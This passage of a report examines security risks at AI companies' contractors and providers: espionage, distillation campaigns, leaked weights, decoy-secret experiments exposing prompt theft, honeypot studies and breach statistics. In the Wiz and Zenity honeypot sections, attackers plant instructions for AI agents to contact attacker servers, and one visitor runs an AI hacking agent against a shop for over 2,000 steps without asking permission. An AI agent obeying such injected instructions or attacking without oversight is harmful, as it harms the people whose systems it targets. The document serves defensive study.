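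In March 2025, Microsoft described a newer version of this approach, in which a Chinese espionage group it calls Silk Typhoon stole keys and credentials from IT and cloud suppliers and used them to get into the systems of the suppliers' customers. The thief who used a key exposed at Fireworks to copy Cursor's coding records took a similar route. But Microsoft described Silk Typhoon as interested in matters such as US government policy and law-enforcement investigations, not in how AI companies train their models.

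In 2026 China itself claimed that an outsourced IT contractor had passed research data to a foreign intelligence service. Outsiders can do little to verify this, and China has an interest in presenting itself as a victim of espionage. Still, the claim suggests that Chinese officials also see contractors as a way for spies to gain access.

At least one state has very likely tried this method on a data vendor. States have used it for years, and the vendors hold material that a rival AI industry would want. This is an inference from motive and past behaviour, and no public attribution yet confirms it.

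The latest campaign to involve AI targeted people outside the labs. A group that the security company Proofpoint calls TA419 sent deceptive emails to American experts on AI policy, and Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) describes several attempts in July. *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (Otto, 2026) reports that the first message invited the expert to join an advisory committee or contribute to a report, apparently in the name of a former White House official or a well-known economist. It did not ask for a password. Anyone who replied received a link to a fake Microsoft sign-in page. The page relied partly on Microsoft's real systems, so the expert could enter a password and complete the second security check as usual while the attackers captured the session.

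*Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reports that fewer than ten people received the emails and that Proofpoint thought the attackers were interested in how the United States makes policy, not in stealing technology. Otto adds that Proofpoint identified no victims and did not say whether the attackers got into any account. The campaign is therefore not evidence that a state stole AI technology.

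The technique could work well on contractors, however. In February TA419 posed as a senior Anthropic employee. Such an email might surprise a policy analyst, but an outside evaluator or a project manager at a data vendor may receive real ones every day, with links to shared documents.

Proofpoint based its attribution on the malware, the servers and the choice of targets, and did not tie the group directly to the Chinese government. Using the targets as evidence is reasonable but slightly circular. If investigators attribute an attack to China partly because the victims work on subjects that interest China, the attack is not fully independent evidence that China targets such people.

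In an earlier campaign, in May 2024, a Chinese-speaking group emailed malware to fewer than ten people connected with one leading American AI organisation, according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024), citing Proofpoint. The group approached them directly, not through a vendor. The fact that its members spoke Chinese doesn't show that they worked for the state.

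Which campaigns are known depends heavily on who is looking. Proofpoint protects email, so it finds deceptive emails, and Microsoft finds intrusions into the systems it monitors. Neither is well placed to notice a labeller who passed an identity check and then read a project's instructions on behalf of a foreign intelligence service. The victims might not notice anything unusual to report either.

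Investigators also withhold evidence. Security companies do not want to teach attackers how to avoid detection, and intelligence agencies protect their sources. These are good reasons, but readers must then decide how far to trust the accuser. They can consider the accuser's timing and interests, and whether anyone else made the same accusation using different records.

### Distillation as a rival route

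The US government's most detailed accusation about AI concerns distillation, which requires no stolen files. The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made it in a joint advisory of September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (pieces of words) from American models over millions of requests since at least late 2024, and call this the core of the companies' development strategy.

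The companies avoid regional restrictions by spreading their requests across many routes. Some requests go through the labs' own developer services, some through cloud companies that offer American models, and some through aggregators that hide who sent them. The companies also use a grey market of resellers called "transfer stations" and buy premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share. When a lab blocks one route, software switches to another.

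According to Just Security, Anthropic said in February 2026 that three of these companies had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks, so a lab looking at one account at a time could easily miss the campaign.

The evidence that the Chinese state was involved is weaker. The agencies write that the government was "likely" aware, but a government can know about a profitable practice without having ordered it. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House blamed mostly China-based actors in an April memo, shortly before a planned visit by President Trump to Beijing. The Chinese embassy called that accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

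Some details in the advisory cannot be right as written. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released it at the end of September 2025. They also say DeepSeek used the listed models to train R1 and V3, but the first version of R1 appeared in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed. DeepSeek later updated R1 and V3, which may explain part of the problem. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and build on, so using it did not require getting around any restriction.

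These errors do not refute the main accusation. In February, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each reported attempts to extract their models' abilities, and each could examine its own traffic. The agencies may have relied on these companies' records, so the advisory may not be independent confirmation. The three labs also compete with the companies they accuse.

Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that people largely accept some research uses of distillation, provided the researchers are not building a commercial competitor to the model they distill. The six companies sell competing models, so that exception would not cover them if the accusation is correct.

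For a Chinese lab, distillation is an alternative to stealing data from a vendor or buying it lawfully. It is quick and covers the newest public models. The agencies say, for example, that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. A company that can collect thousands of good coding sessions this way has less reason to steal a vendor's. But a model's answers do not show the grading rules behind them or how its maker chose the training data, and nobody can distil an unreleased model without access to it. Distillation therefore does little to reduce the incentive to steal labelling instructions or testers' logins.

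It also makes AI companies depend on some of their contractors to detect theft. A cloud company that offers an American model may know which customer is sending the questions when the model's maker does not. The agencies therefore recommend that model makers, cloud platforms and aggregators compare their records to find campaigns spread across all of them.

### No confirmed theft of finished weights

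A thief with a model's weights could produce unlimited answers without distillation accounts. The International AI Safety Report identified no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025. In the year since, no government, court or AI company seems to have confirmed the theft of a leading model's finished weights. The incomplete models exposed at Fireworks in October 2026 are the closest case, but they were probably adaptations of free models.

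But weights have also leaked without a break-in. In 2023 someone posted Meta's first Llama model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of an older Mistral model. In both cases the leak seems to have come from outsiders who were allowed to have the weights, as some contractors are. Both leaks became public because the copies appeared online.

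A state that stole a model would have no reason to publish it. It could run the model in a closed facility for years, and the owner might never find out. The lack of a confirmed theft is therefore weaker evidence that intelligence services have not stolen a model than that extortion groups have not. The size of the files would not necessarily prevent a theft. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, about a quarter of what Lapsus$ claimed to have copied from Mercor.

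The distillation campaigns are a modest reason to doubt that the six Chinese companies have the weights of the American models they queried. The agencies say the companies kept paying for accounts and switching between resellers to get answers. A company with its own copy of Claude could have generated the same answers without the risk that Anthropic would notice or block it. This reasoning does not apply to a Chinese intelligence service that keeps a stolen model to itself, or to any other country.

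## Decoy experiments

To detect a theft that would otherwise go unnoticed, researchers can plant a fake secret and wait for somebody to use it. Between July and November 2026, a team at the industrial security company Dragos sent about two million prompts containing fake secrets through widely used AI services. HD Moore, the company's chief research officer, published the results in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026). Intruders had stolen data from at least three inference providers, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them.

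### How a planted secret identifies its reader

*Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the team put each secret in a single prompt to a single provider and never reused the secret. The secrets were keys to empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service (AWS), passwords, unique web links and references to private code repositories. Dragos could see every attempt to use one.

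The team might send key A in a prompt to one provider and key B in a prompt to another. The keys are too long to guess, so anyone who later tries key A must have got it from the first prompt or a copy of it. The test works even if the provider doesn't cooperate or notice. If a thief had stolen Dragos's own list of secrets instead, keys sent to many unrelated providers would be tried together.

The key does not show exactly where on its route the thief read it. A prompt may pass through a router, which forwards requests to whichever provider is cheapest or fastest, and that provider may forward the prompt again. Sending more prompts by other routes can narrow down where the theft happened.

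Some kinds of bait also provide better evidence than others. Many ordinary programs open links automatically, for instance to check them for malware, so an opened link shows that something read the prompt but not that anyone meant harm. An attempt to log in with a key is more suspicious, especially if the visitor then starts searching the account.

### Three breached providers

The earliest breach began in mid-July and the largest came in late October. During a few short windows that month, Dragos sent one provider a couple of hundred AWS keys, each in its own request. The intruder took every one, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). Some of the keys were in requests the provider rejected before any model ran. An intruder on the machines that run the models would not have seen those requests, so the intruder here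 was probably copying traffic as it first reached the provider.

The intruder tested some keys within hours, searched the accounts for stored files and passwords, and tried to create new users to keep access. A security scanner checking for leaked keys would not do that. On 1 November the intruder began using ARTEX, an AI tool for testing computer defences, but only to check which of the keys still worked.

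Many providers let customers ask for Zero Data Retention (ZDR), which means the provider does not routinely store a prompt or its answer after processing. In two of the three breaches, the thief took requests marked ZDR, according to *Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026), a German blog post on the study. Moore said that a privacy flag does not help against an attacker who is already inside.

Real customers' requests went through the same machines, and Dragos thinks the intruders almost certainly copied those too. The October result partly supports this. All of the roughly 200 baits were stolen, which would have had about a 5% chance of happening if the intruders had been catching only 98.5% of requests. (This assumes that Dragos chose the windows in advance, not afterwards because keys had leaked.) But every bait contained a key, so the result would have been the same if the intruders' software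 kept only requests with keys in them. Customers who sent keys in those windows therefore probably lost them, but customers who sent grading rules would have lost them only if the intruders kept everything.

Dragos suspects that one attacker was behind two of the breaches, because someone used both providers' secrets from a single rented server. A buyer who got the secrets from two different thieves would leave the same evidence.

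Dragos has not named the three providers, but one is probably Together AI, an American company that runs open models. In *Security event* (2026), Together AI told customers about an incident involving prompts from June and July. The company had collected samples of customers' prompts for testing and kept them in a private Hugging Face repository. One of its AI coding agents then published a credential for that repository by mistake, as Faisal explains in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (2026). An outsider downloaded the samples and tested secrets found in them, according to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*. Five of those secrets were decoys planted by security researchers.

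The dates also fit, since the last main batch of samples came from 14 July and Dragos dates its earliest breach to mid-July. The largest breach overlaps in time with the October intrusions at Fireworks, but that is not enough to identify the provider.

If Together was one of the three, its account shows how much the decoys could not detect. They could reveal that someone had the prompts, but not that the thief had found them in a store of test samples or that a coding agent had published the credential.

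### Sellers who read their customers' prompts

Dragos also sent prompts through a marketplace where anyone can sell access to AI models and the cheapest seller gets the request. Some sellers obtained prompts without a break-in by offering the lowest prices, switching on logging and reading what came through.

They seemed to be individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts, typed login attempts by hand and tested several of the planted keys. This thief was much less capable than the one who copied a provider's incoming traffic, but a customer's key is just as exposed to both.

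One of the keys tested in France had reached the marketplace through a router that forwarded part of its traffic there. The router's customers did not know that the marketplace was in the chain, let alone which seller had their prompt. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped forwarding the traffic. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes in all and found several hundred systems that it could not identify.

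An AI company that checks its contractor's security would therefore also need to know where the contractor sends its requests. If Quill, the invented vendor in the lease example, had a model check Dana's answers through a cheap router, Larch's grading rules could end up on a stranger's home computer without anyone breaking into Quill.

### MiniMax and the opened links

Dragos found that software at a Chinese AI lab opened the links in more than half of the prompts Dragos sent to the lab's models between July and October. The share was about two-thirds for prompts marked "no data collection" or zero data retention (ZDR), so those settings evidently did not stop the software. Prompts sent to American hosting companies that resell the lab's models triggered the same software, so customers who had dealt only with an American company were sending their prompts to China.

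The original report did not name the lab. Dragos has since identified it as MiniMax, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), which cites Reuters.

MiniMax said on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in logs and opened some of them automatically, as reported in *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community. MiniMax has switched this off on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the links from its security logs. Apart from the opened links, it found no sign in the requests it checked that third parties had received prompts or answers.

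The explanation is plausible for most of what Dragos saw. Automatic software would account for the large number of opened links. *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026) reports a delay of 40 to 130 hours, which a queue of links waiting for inspection could explain. The explanation is still an admission that MiniMax kept parts of requests that customers had asked it not to keep.

Two observations fit less well with the explanation that security software was checking links. A program on another cloud tried to copy private code repositories mentioned in the prompts, though security software has little need to copy a whole repository to find out whether a link is dangerous. The program also did this only for prompts sent to this lab's models.

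In the second case, someone posted a secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt containing it. Within two minutes, people had opened it on three desktops and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, and concluded that whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. If the chat belonged to MiniMax's staff, a simpler explanation is that they copied the link from the company's log of links, which would also have contained the complete address. They may just have been looking into Dragos's complaint.

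It is unclear whether anyone outside MiniMax received the prompts. Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026), summarising the Reuters story of 26 November, describes those who opened the links as unidentified. MiniMax's records could settle this, but the company has deleted some of the most relevant ones.

### How OpenRouter and the providers responded

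The router OpenRouter advertises more than 600 models from over 80 providers, according to *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* (Rašić, 2026). On 22 November, three days after Moore's report, OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model). It also notified all customers who might have lost data. OpenRouter wrote in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

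OpenRouter included some endpoints as a precaution, so the figure of 125 is not a count of leaking endpoints. The three providers that Dragos found breached may not be the three that OpenRouter removed. OpenRouter had not named the providers it removed by 1 December, and it may have removed one for ignoring its own privacy policy.

By then three providers, Together, Phala and Novita, had published notices that OpenRouter links to. Novita's notice concerns requests to MiniMax's models. Atlas Cloud, which also resells those models, went further than MiniMax and told customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of the models as exposed. This is the safer assumption for customers, since replacing a key takes little effort.

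Rašić, a software developer, argues that this was not a security breach and that providers had simply broken their promises. That is a fair description of the marketplace sellers and perhaps of MiniMax, but not of the three providers where outsiders stole data. A router can drop a provider that breaks its promises, but asking about privacy policies won't reveal that an honest provider has an intruder.

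OpenRouter now plans to run similar tests continuously. It is also checking where providers forward requests, and endpoints that lost their ZDR status must pass validation to regain it. Regular tests should catch careless providers and ordinary thieves. They will probably work less well on a dishonest provider that expects them, since it can read prompts without using any key it finds.

The three breaches do not establish a breach rate for the industry. If Dragos had tested exactly the 80 providers on OpenRouter, three would be about 4%, but it also tested other routes and would not have counted an intruder who never used a planted key. The study covered companies that run or resell models, not data vendors such as Mercor or Surge, which hold far more of the labs' instructions.

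Dragos sells software supply-chain security among other products, so it gains when companies worry about their suppliers. But there is other evidence for its main findings. Together has disclosed a theft that included researchers' decoys, and MiniMax has admitted opening links.

### Decoy systems at Wiz and Zenity

Researchers can reverse Dragos's method by running a honeypot, a fake system with no legitimate users, and recording what visitors do there. This shows attackers' behaviour in detail but cannot show which real companies they have breached.

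The security company Wiz describes three months of such recordings in *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*. Its decoys imitated common AI software, including LiteLLM, the program involved in the Mercor breach; Ollama, which runs models on a company's own machines; and Langflow, which people use to build AI agents.

Many attackers wanted computing power. Some exploited a flaw in LiteLLM to install software that mines cryptocurrency. Others sent AI agents instructions to contact a server that the attackers controlled. If an agent made contact, the attackers knew it would follow their instructions. When these attacks succeeded, the attackers also installed mining software. Wiz did not capture the wording of the instructions, but reconstructed a likely version from published techniques and the agents' behaviour.

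Attackers who got into the LiteLLM decoys also looked for the LiteLLM master key. The key was in the running program's memory rather than in a file, so they must have known how LiteLLM works or had a tool made by someone who did. They then queried the decoys for a list of the AI models they could reach. According to Wiz, this list helps an attacker decide whether to steal the key, use the models at the owner's expense or move on.

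LiteLLM attracts this attention because companies often run it as a gateway, a central server through which all their applications reach AI models. A gateway may hold keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft's Azure and Google, as well as permissions for the company's cloud account and internal tools, so breaking into it can yield as much as breaking into several applications. Microsoft (2026) observed the same priority in an attack on a real LiteLLM gateway, where the intruder first collected the provider keys, the master key and database credentials.

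The decoys' weak security was also realistic. Wiz scanned 3,074 gateways on the internet and found that 294 of them (nearly 10%) accepted a well-known example key as their administrator key, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026). A few of the 294 might themselves have been decoys, since Wiz's own study included decoys with that key.

Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, ran decoy gateways, model servers and agents on several cloud providers in different regions. It recorded nearly 10,000 attack attempts, according to *Proof Over Prediction*. Almost 3,000 belonged to one campaign that tried to make LiteLLM send its master key and provider keys to the attackers. Nearly 600 more exploited a LiteLLM flaw, the first within five days of the flaw becoming public on 10 April.

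These figures count requests rather than attackers. The 600 came from only eight internet addresses, and the 3,000 from a little over 20. One person can use many addresses, so a few people with automated tools could have produced a large part of Zenity's total. The speed is more informative than the volume because it shows that a contractor who installs security updates once a month may install them too late.

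Some visitors used Zenity's decoys as free AI services. One group was running a team of five AI agents and turned to the decoy after using up its paid credit. Another visitor targeted a French online shop with an AI hacking agent, instructing it to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission. Zenity could read all this because whoever runs the machine sees the requests, which is also how the marketplace sellers could read their customers' prompts.

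Both companies have an interest in making the threat look serious. Wiz ends its article with a list of its products, and Zenity says it turns its findings into detection rules for its customers. That interest is more likely to have influenced which incidents they chose to describe than to have altered the records themselves. The two studies also agree on the main point, that attackers go after the keys in LiteLLM.

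### What the intruders wanted

Most intruders whose aims are visible wanted computing power, credentials or free use of a model. Researchers have also linked Qilin, a ransomware group, to attacks using one of the LiteLLM flaws that Wiz saw. No visitor to the decoys is known to have looked for training data or labelling instructions.

This suggests that thieves often take AI secrets by accident. Someone who copies a provider's traffic to search it for keys also copies whatever else the customers sent, which is how the thief in the Cursor case got the coding records. A thief could therefore take a lab's grading rules from a vendor without knowing what they are. The harm to the lab depends on whether the thief keeps the files and meets a buyer who understands them.

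The decoys provide little evidence about thieves who want AI secrets for their own sake, because they contained none. Wiz and Zenity put generic software on the open internet, which mainly attracts people scanning for any weak machine. A foreign intelligence service or rival lab interested in training methods would go to a company known to have them. Dragos's prompts did pass through real providers, but its bait was also credentials, links and code. Someone who read a customer's grading rules and used them to train a model would not have touched that bait. In the three studies, the attempts to copy private repositories came closest to showing an interest in the content itself, but nobody has established who made them.

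Catching that kind of thief would take a different decoy. Larch could invent a legal term, define it in the instructions it sends to Quill and use it nowhere else. If a competitor's model later gave the same definition, Larch could conclude that the instructions had probably leaked. The test would be slow. It could also easily miss a theft, because a model may not learn a term it has seen only a few times, and a competitor might copy the grading method without the wording.

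## Surveys and scans of contractor security

Decoys can reveal an intruder at a particular provider, but they can't show how many other contractors would be easy to break into. Nobody has published that figure for the firms that serve AI companies. The closest substitutes are breach statistics from all industries, scans of AI companies' public code, and the security scores of American defence contractors, which face unusually formal checks by their customer.

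### Third parties in breaches generally

The annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) from the telecommunications company Verizon pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate breaches. The *2026 DBIR* (2026) found third-party involvement in 48% of more than 22,000 breaches. The share was 30% of 12,195 breaches in the *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) and 15% of 10,626 in the *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024), up from 9% the year before. The 2026 report covers cases from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so it includes none of the 2026 thefts from AI contractors.

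These figures are shares of breaches, so they don't mean that 48% of contractors are insecure. A company may have hundreds of suppliers that never cause a breach.

Part of the latest rise probably comes from how Verizon collects its cases. For the 2026 edition it added contributors and gathered more data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns. The dataset grew by about 9,800 breaches, while the number involving third parties grew by about 6,900. A campaign that exploits one flaw in a popular product can breach hundreds of organizations, and Verizon counts each of those breaches as involving a third party. Bulk collection could therefore raise the share even if suppliers' security stayed the same. The earlier doubling is better evidence of a real increase, because the dataset grew by only 15% that year.

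### What counts as a third party

When Verizon introduced the measure in 2024, it chose the "broadest possible interpretation" of the term. A breach counts if the attacker got in through a supplier's connection or credentials, as when the key that Fireworks exposed gave access to Cursor's storage. It counts if the supplier was holding the data, as Fireworks held Notion's transcripts. It also counts if the attacker used a tampered or faulty program, even if its maker had no access to the victim's systems.

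Verizon's most debatable choice, which it called controversial itself, is to include ordinary software flaws. If a company fails to fix a flaw in its email server for a year after the maker has released a fix, and someone breaks in through that flaw, Verizon counts a third-party breach. The company could have prevented that breach on its own by installing the fix.

In the 2026 edition of Verizon's report, attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of about 20,000 breaches, a set that excludes errors and insider misuse. Those cases are about 28% of all breaches, and Verizon counts most of them as third-party. Subtracting between half and all of them from the 48% of breaches counted as third-party leaves roughly 20 to 34% of all breaches. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because some breaches involve both a software flaw and a supplier's access.

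The industry figures also suggest that software flaws have a large effect. The executive summary of Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers six industries in detail. Retail has the highest share of third-party breaches (68%) and the highest share that began with a software flaw (42%). Healthcare has the lowest shares, 32% and 20%.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) uses a narrower measure, sorting breaches by how the attacker first got in. Phishing is the most common route, at 16%, so compromised suppliers cannot account for more than that. Verizon also puts phishing at 16%, so much of the two studies' disagreement about third parties probably comes from their different definitions.

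An AI company choosing a data vendor should pay more attention to the narrower figures, because a flaw in its own email server would be just as dangerous if the company had no data vendor.

Black Kite, a company that assesses suppliers' security, verified 136 breaches at suppliers in 2025, according to Kiteworks' *AI Supply Chain Breach*. They affected 719 named organisations and roughly 26,000 unnamed ones, or almost 200 per breach. The public learned of a breach after a median of 73 days. Mercor confirmed its breach a week after the poisoned release, and OpenAI announced the one at Mixpanel 17 days after Mixpanel noticed it. AI contractors may disclose breaches unusually quickly, or the slower cases may not be public yet.

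### Weak logins at suppliers

Verizon also has some direct evidence about suppliers' security, from a partner that can see settings inside their cloud accounts. The evidence covers 7,513 cases of missing or faulty multifactor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Suppliers fixed half of these cases within about a month, but roughly a third remained open. Only 23% of the suppliers fixed all of theirs. That percentage seems to cover only suppliers that had at least one case, so it doesn't mean that 77% of all suppliers lack multifactor login.

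Weak passwords and excessive permissions lasted much longer. In a smaller sample of 354, suppliers took almost eight months to fix half of them. One reason is that a missing login step is easy to recognise, but judging whether a worker or program has too much access requires knowing what they do. At a data vendor, where workers join and leave projects every few weeks, permissions would go out of date especially quickly.

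In a separate dataset covering organisations in general, 37% had at least one administrator account on rented cloud infrastructure with multifactor login switched off. The figure was only 14% for accounts at Snowflake, a data-storage company. Thieves had used stolen logins to steal data from many Snowflake customers in 2024, and Verizon thinks most customers learned from this.

Kiteworks, which sells data protection, surveyed 225 organisations and found that 87% had no joint plan with their partners for responding to a breach and 84% had no automatic way to cut off a partner's access. Surveys that security vendors run or pay for are weaker evidence than audits, because the vendors choose the questions and benefit when companies feel unprepared.

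### Secrets in AI companies' public code

In 2025 Wiz searched GitHub, where programmers store and share code, for exposed secrets belonging to companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies. Wiz's *Exposure Report* found verified secrets, such as working keys and tokens, at 65% of the companies, excluding the few with no GitHub presence. Wiz does not give the exact number, but the percentage implies about 30 companies.

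Wiz searched more widely than an ordinary scan would, checking old versions of files, deleted copies of projects, the logs of automated tasks, and the personal projects of employees and other contributors. A narrower search would probably have found fewer leaks, but the wide search is a fair test because a thief can look in the same places. One company had leaked a secret even though it had no public projects and only 14 members on GitHub.

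The hit rate gives equal weight to trivial and valuable keys. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, had exposed a key to its own paid service. LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, had exposed keys that could manage its account on a monitoring platform. The worst leak was at a company that Wiz does not name, where a token in a deleted copy of a project gave access to about 1,000 private models and employees' keys exposed the training data of many private models.

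Wiz did not report that anyone else had used these keys. But a thief who found the token would not have needed to attack a contractor. The scan is therefore evidence that contractors are not always the easiest way in. It cannot show whether contractors are less secure than AI developers, because the list mixes developers with their suppliers.

Almost half of Wiz's warnings either didn't reach the leaking company or got no reply, although LangChain and ElevenLabs fixed their leaks promptly. In a separate sample of 141 secrets leaked on GitHub, Verizon found that the median leak took 94 days to fix. An intruder in the Dragos experiment tested some stolen keys within hours.

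### How defence contractors score themselves

Contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information for the US military must meet 110 security requirements. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses an average of just under three for each requirement it doesn't meet, so the lowest possible score is −203.

The research firm Merrill surveyed 302 contractors for the compliance company CyberSheath (MeriTalk, 2026). The average self-assessed score rose from −25 in 2022 to −12 in 2024, 33 in 2025 and 51 in 2026. A contractor with a score of 51 would be missing about 20 of the 110 requirements, if the missing ones were of average weight.

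These averages leave out contractors that had not submitted a score, a third of the sample in 2026. The median for 2025 was 60, much higher than the average of 33, according to CyberSheath's *New Study Reveals Only 1% of Defense Contractors Fully Ready* (2025). Some very low scores must have pulled the average down, and 17% of contractors reported negative scores.

The contractors also trust their scores less than they used to. In 2024, 94% of those with a score were extremely or very confident that it was accurate, but this fell to 89% in 2025 and 65% in 2026. One possible reason is that the government planned to require outside assessments from November 2026, so contractors had to consider whether they could prove what they had reported. If they had also corrected their mistakes, the average score should have risen more slowly or even fallen. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors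 Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026) dates the survey to May, two months before the government suspended that plan.

### What auditors and assessors found

Government audits give a less favourable picture. In 2019, the DoD Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, audited contractors it had selected by judgement, not at random. JD Supra's *Vulnerable Systems* reports that the office's detailed review of nine contractors found inconsistent use of strong passwords and multifactor login, and flaws that contractors had failed to fix. Three years later, an audit of academic and research contractors led the office to recommend checks on multifactor login and on how quickly contractors fixed flaws.

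Crusius (2023) writes in *Department of Defense Issues Report Critical of Contractor Cybersecurity Compliance* that a 2023 report on common weaknesses followed the watchdog's work on five Justice Department investigations. Contractors under investigation probably have weaker security than average, so these audits show which problems recur but not what share of contractors have them.

The Pentagon's assessment centre comes closer to giving a rate. An older README article, *Thousands of Pentagon contractors could buckle under cybersecurity push*, concluded from the centre's numbers that most contractors could not pass a rigorous assessment.

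A contractor's own score can be far higher than an outsider's. MORSE Corp gave itself 104 points, but an outside audit gave it −142, according to DTC Today's *Your SPRS Score Is a First Impression*, an article on a compliance firm's website. The company settled the resulting case for $4.6 million, of which the whistleblower received $851,000. Such a large error may be rare, since the case became public only because an insider reported it.

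Official assessment results seem to show the opposite. By July 2025, 269 of 277 completed assessments (97%) had been successful, according to ISI's *Cyber AB Monthly Data* (2025). But contractors did not yet need a certificate, so mostly the best prepared would have applied. In the 2026 survey, only 63% of contractors that had undergone an outside assessment said they passed the first time. Both figures could be right if the official count records final results, after contractors have fixed the problems the assessor found.

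By June 2026, 1,717 organisations had a CMMC certificate, according to Summit 7's *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren’t Ready*. BriefGlance's *Veteran-Owned Firm Joins Elite Group to Tackle CMMC Certification Backlog* says more than 80,000 contractors need assessing, so about 2% had a certificate. Most of the rest had probably never taken the assessment.

Self-scores and outside findings differ partly because they cover different contractors. Auditors often choose contractors they suspect of having problems, while early applicants for certificates expect to pass. The method also matters. A contractor can count multifactor login as done once it has bought the software, whereas an assessor may ask for proof that every account uses it. Contractors also need an acceptable score to win work, which gives them a reason to resolve doubts in their own favour. Some of the errors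 are probably unintentional, since 40% of respondents in the 2026 survey rated the difficulty of understanding the requirements at least eight out of ten.

Outside assessments have weaknesses too. Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026) reports that an audit found the Pentagon had not properly checked whether assessment firms met all the conditions for authorisation. A certificate is still better evidence than a self-score, because someone other than the contractor has assessed the contractor's security.

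There may be few new certificates to study, because on 13 July 2026 the Department of War (the Pentagon) suspended the phase of its certification program that would have required outside assessments. It kept self-assessments and some government-led assessments. MeriTalk cites an official estimate that certification costs a small business $593,800.

### The missing figures for AI data vendors

No public dataset covers AI data vendors as a class. Verizon's breach report sorts victims by broad industry codes, and a firm like Mercor could fall under professional, information or administrative services. The 2026 edition counts more than 4,000 breaches under those three codes and does not separate out companies that hold an AI lab's grading rules.

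Defence contractors are an imperfect guide to the security of data vendors. Many are small manufacturers with few technical staff, so a data vendor full of software engineers might do better. But defence contractors have had written requirements and fraud penalties for years, and auditors still found weak passwords. The Wiz scan also suggests that technical skill does not stop a company from leaking keys. Many data vendors probably have similar problems, but nobody has measured how many.

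A useful dataset would need to record the following:

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Every vendor, including those with no known breach | Without the full list, nobody can calculate a rate |
| What each vendor holds for each client | Losing contact details is less serious than losing grading rules or a key to an unreleased model |
| Dated results of outside tests | Self-scores can be badly wrong, and good results go out of date |
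| Subcontractors and shared software | One attack on a program like LiteLLM can reach several vendors at once |
| Dates of entry, discovery and notice to clients | They show how long a thief had to use what was taken |
| What the thief took, and whether this is confirmed, claimed or inferred | A thief's estimate should not become a statistic |
| One identifier for each attack | Analysts can then separate the number of attacks from the number of victims |

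Verizon persuades contributors to share cases by keeping the cases anonymous. Anonymity would be harder to preserve for AI data vendors, because four firms hold most of the American market. A record of a breach at a large vendor with 40,000 contractors would identify Mercor to anyone who follows the industry. The vendors might agree to give details to a neutral body that published only totals.

Breach counts alone would also provide little information about so small a group. If 30 vendors went a year without a breach, the annual risk for each could still be almost 10%, because at that risk all 30 would avoid a breach about one year in twenty. Weak logins and leaked keys are common enough to produce useful figures sooner, and a client can ask a vendor to fix them before anyone breaks in.

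## Why contractors are under-protected: economics and threat models

A client can ask a vendor to fix weak logins, but the vendor would pay for the work and the client would get most of the benefit. Economists modeled this kind of problem long before AI companies had data vendors. Their work explains how a vendor can choose weak security without being careless, and why an AI company with excellent security can still lose its secrets.

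### When one weak vendor is enough

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses the defence of a city to compare three ways people's efforts can combine. If everyone adds stones to the same wall, safety depends on their total effort. If each person builds a separate stretch and attackers climb the lowest one, safety depends on the smallest effort (weakest link). If the city has several walls, safety depends only on the highest (best shot).

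A secret that an AI company copies to several vendors comes close to the weakest-link case, because a thief needs only one copy. In Varian's model, each party weighs its gain from keeping the system secure against what it spends on security. Nobody benefits from being more careful than the least careful party, so the party with the least to gain per dollar spent limits everyone's security. Suppose Larch, the AI company invented for the lease example, thinks its grading rules deserve $5 million of protection, while its vendor, Quill, would spend only $500,000. The rules are only as safe as Quill's spending makes them, and most of what Larch spends guarding its own copy is wasted.

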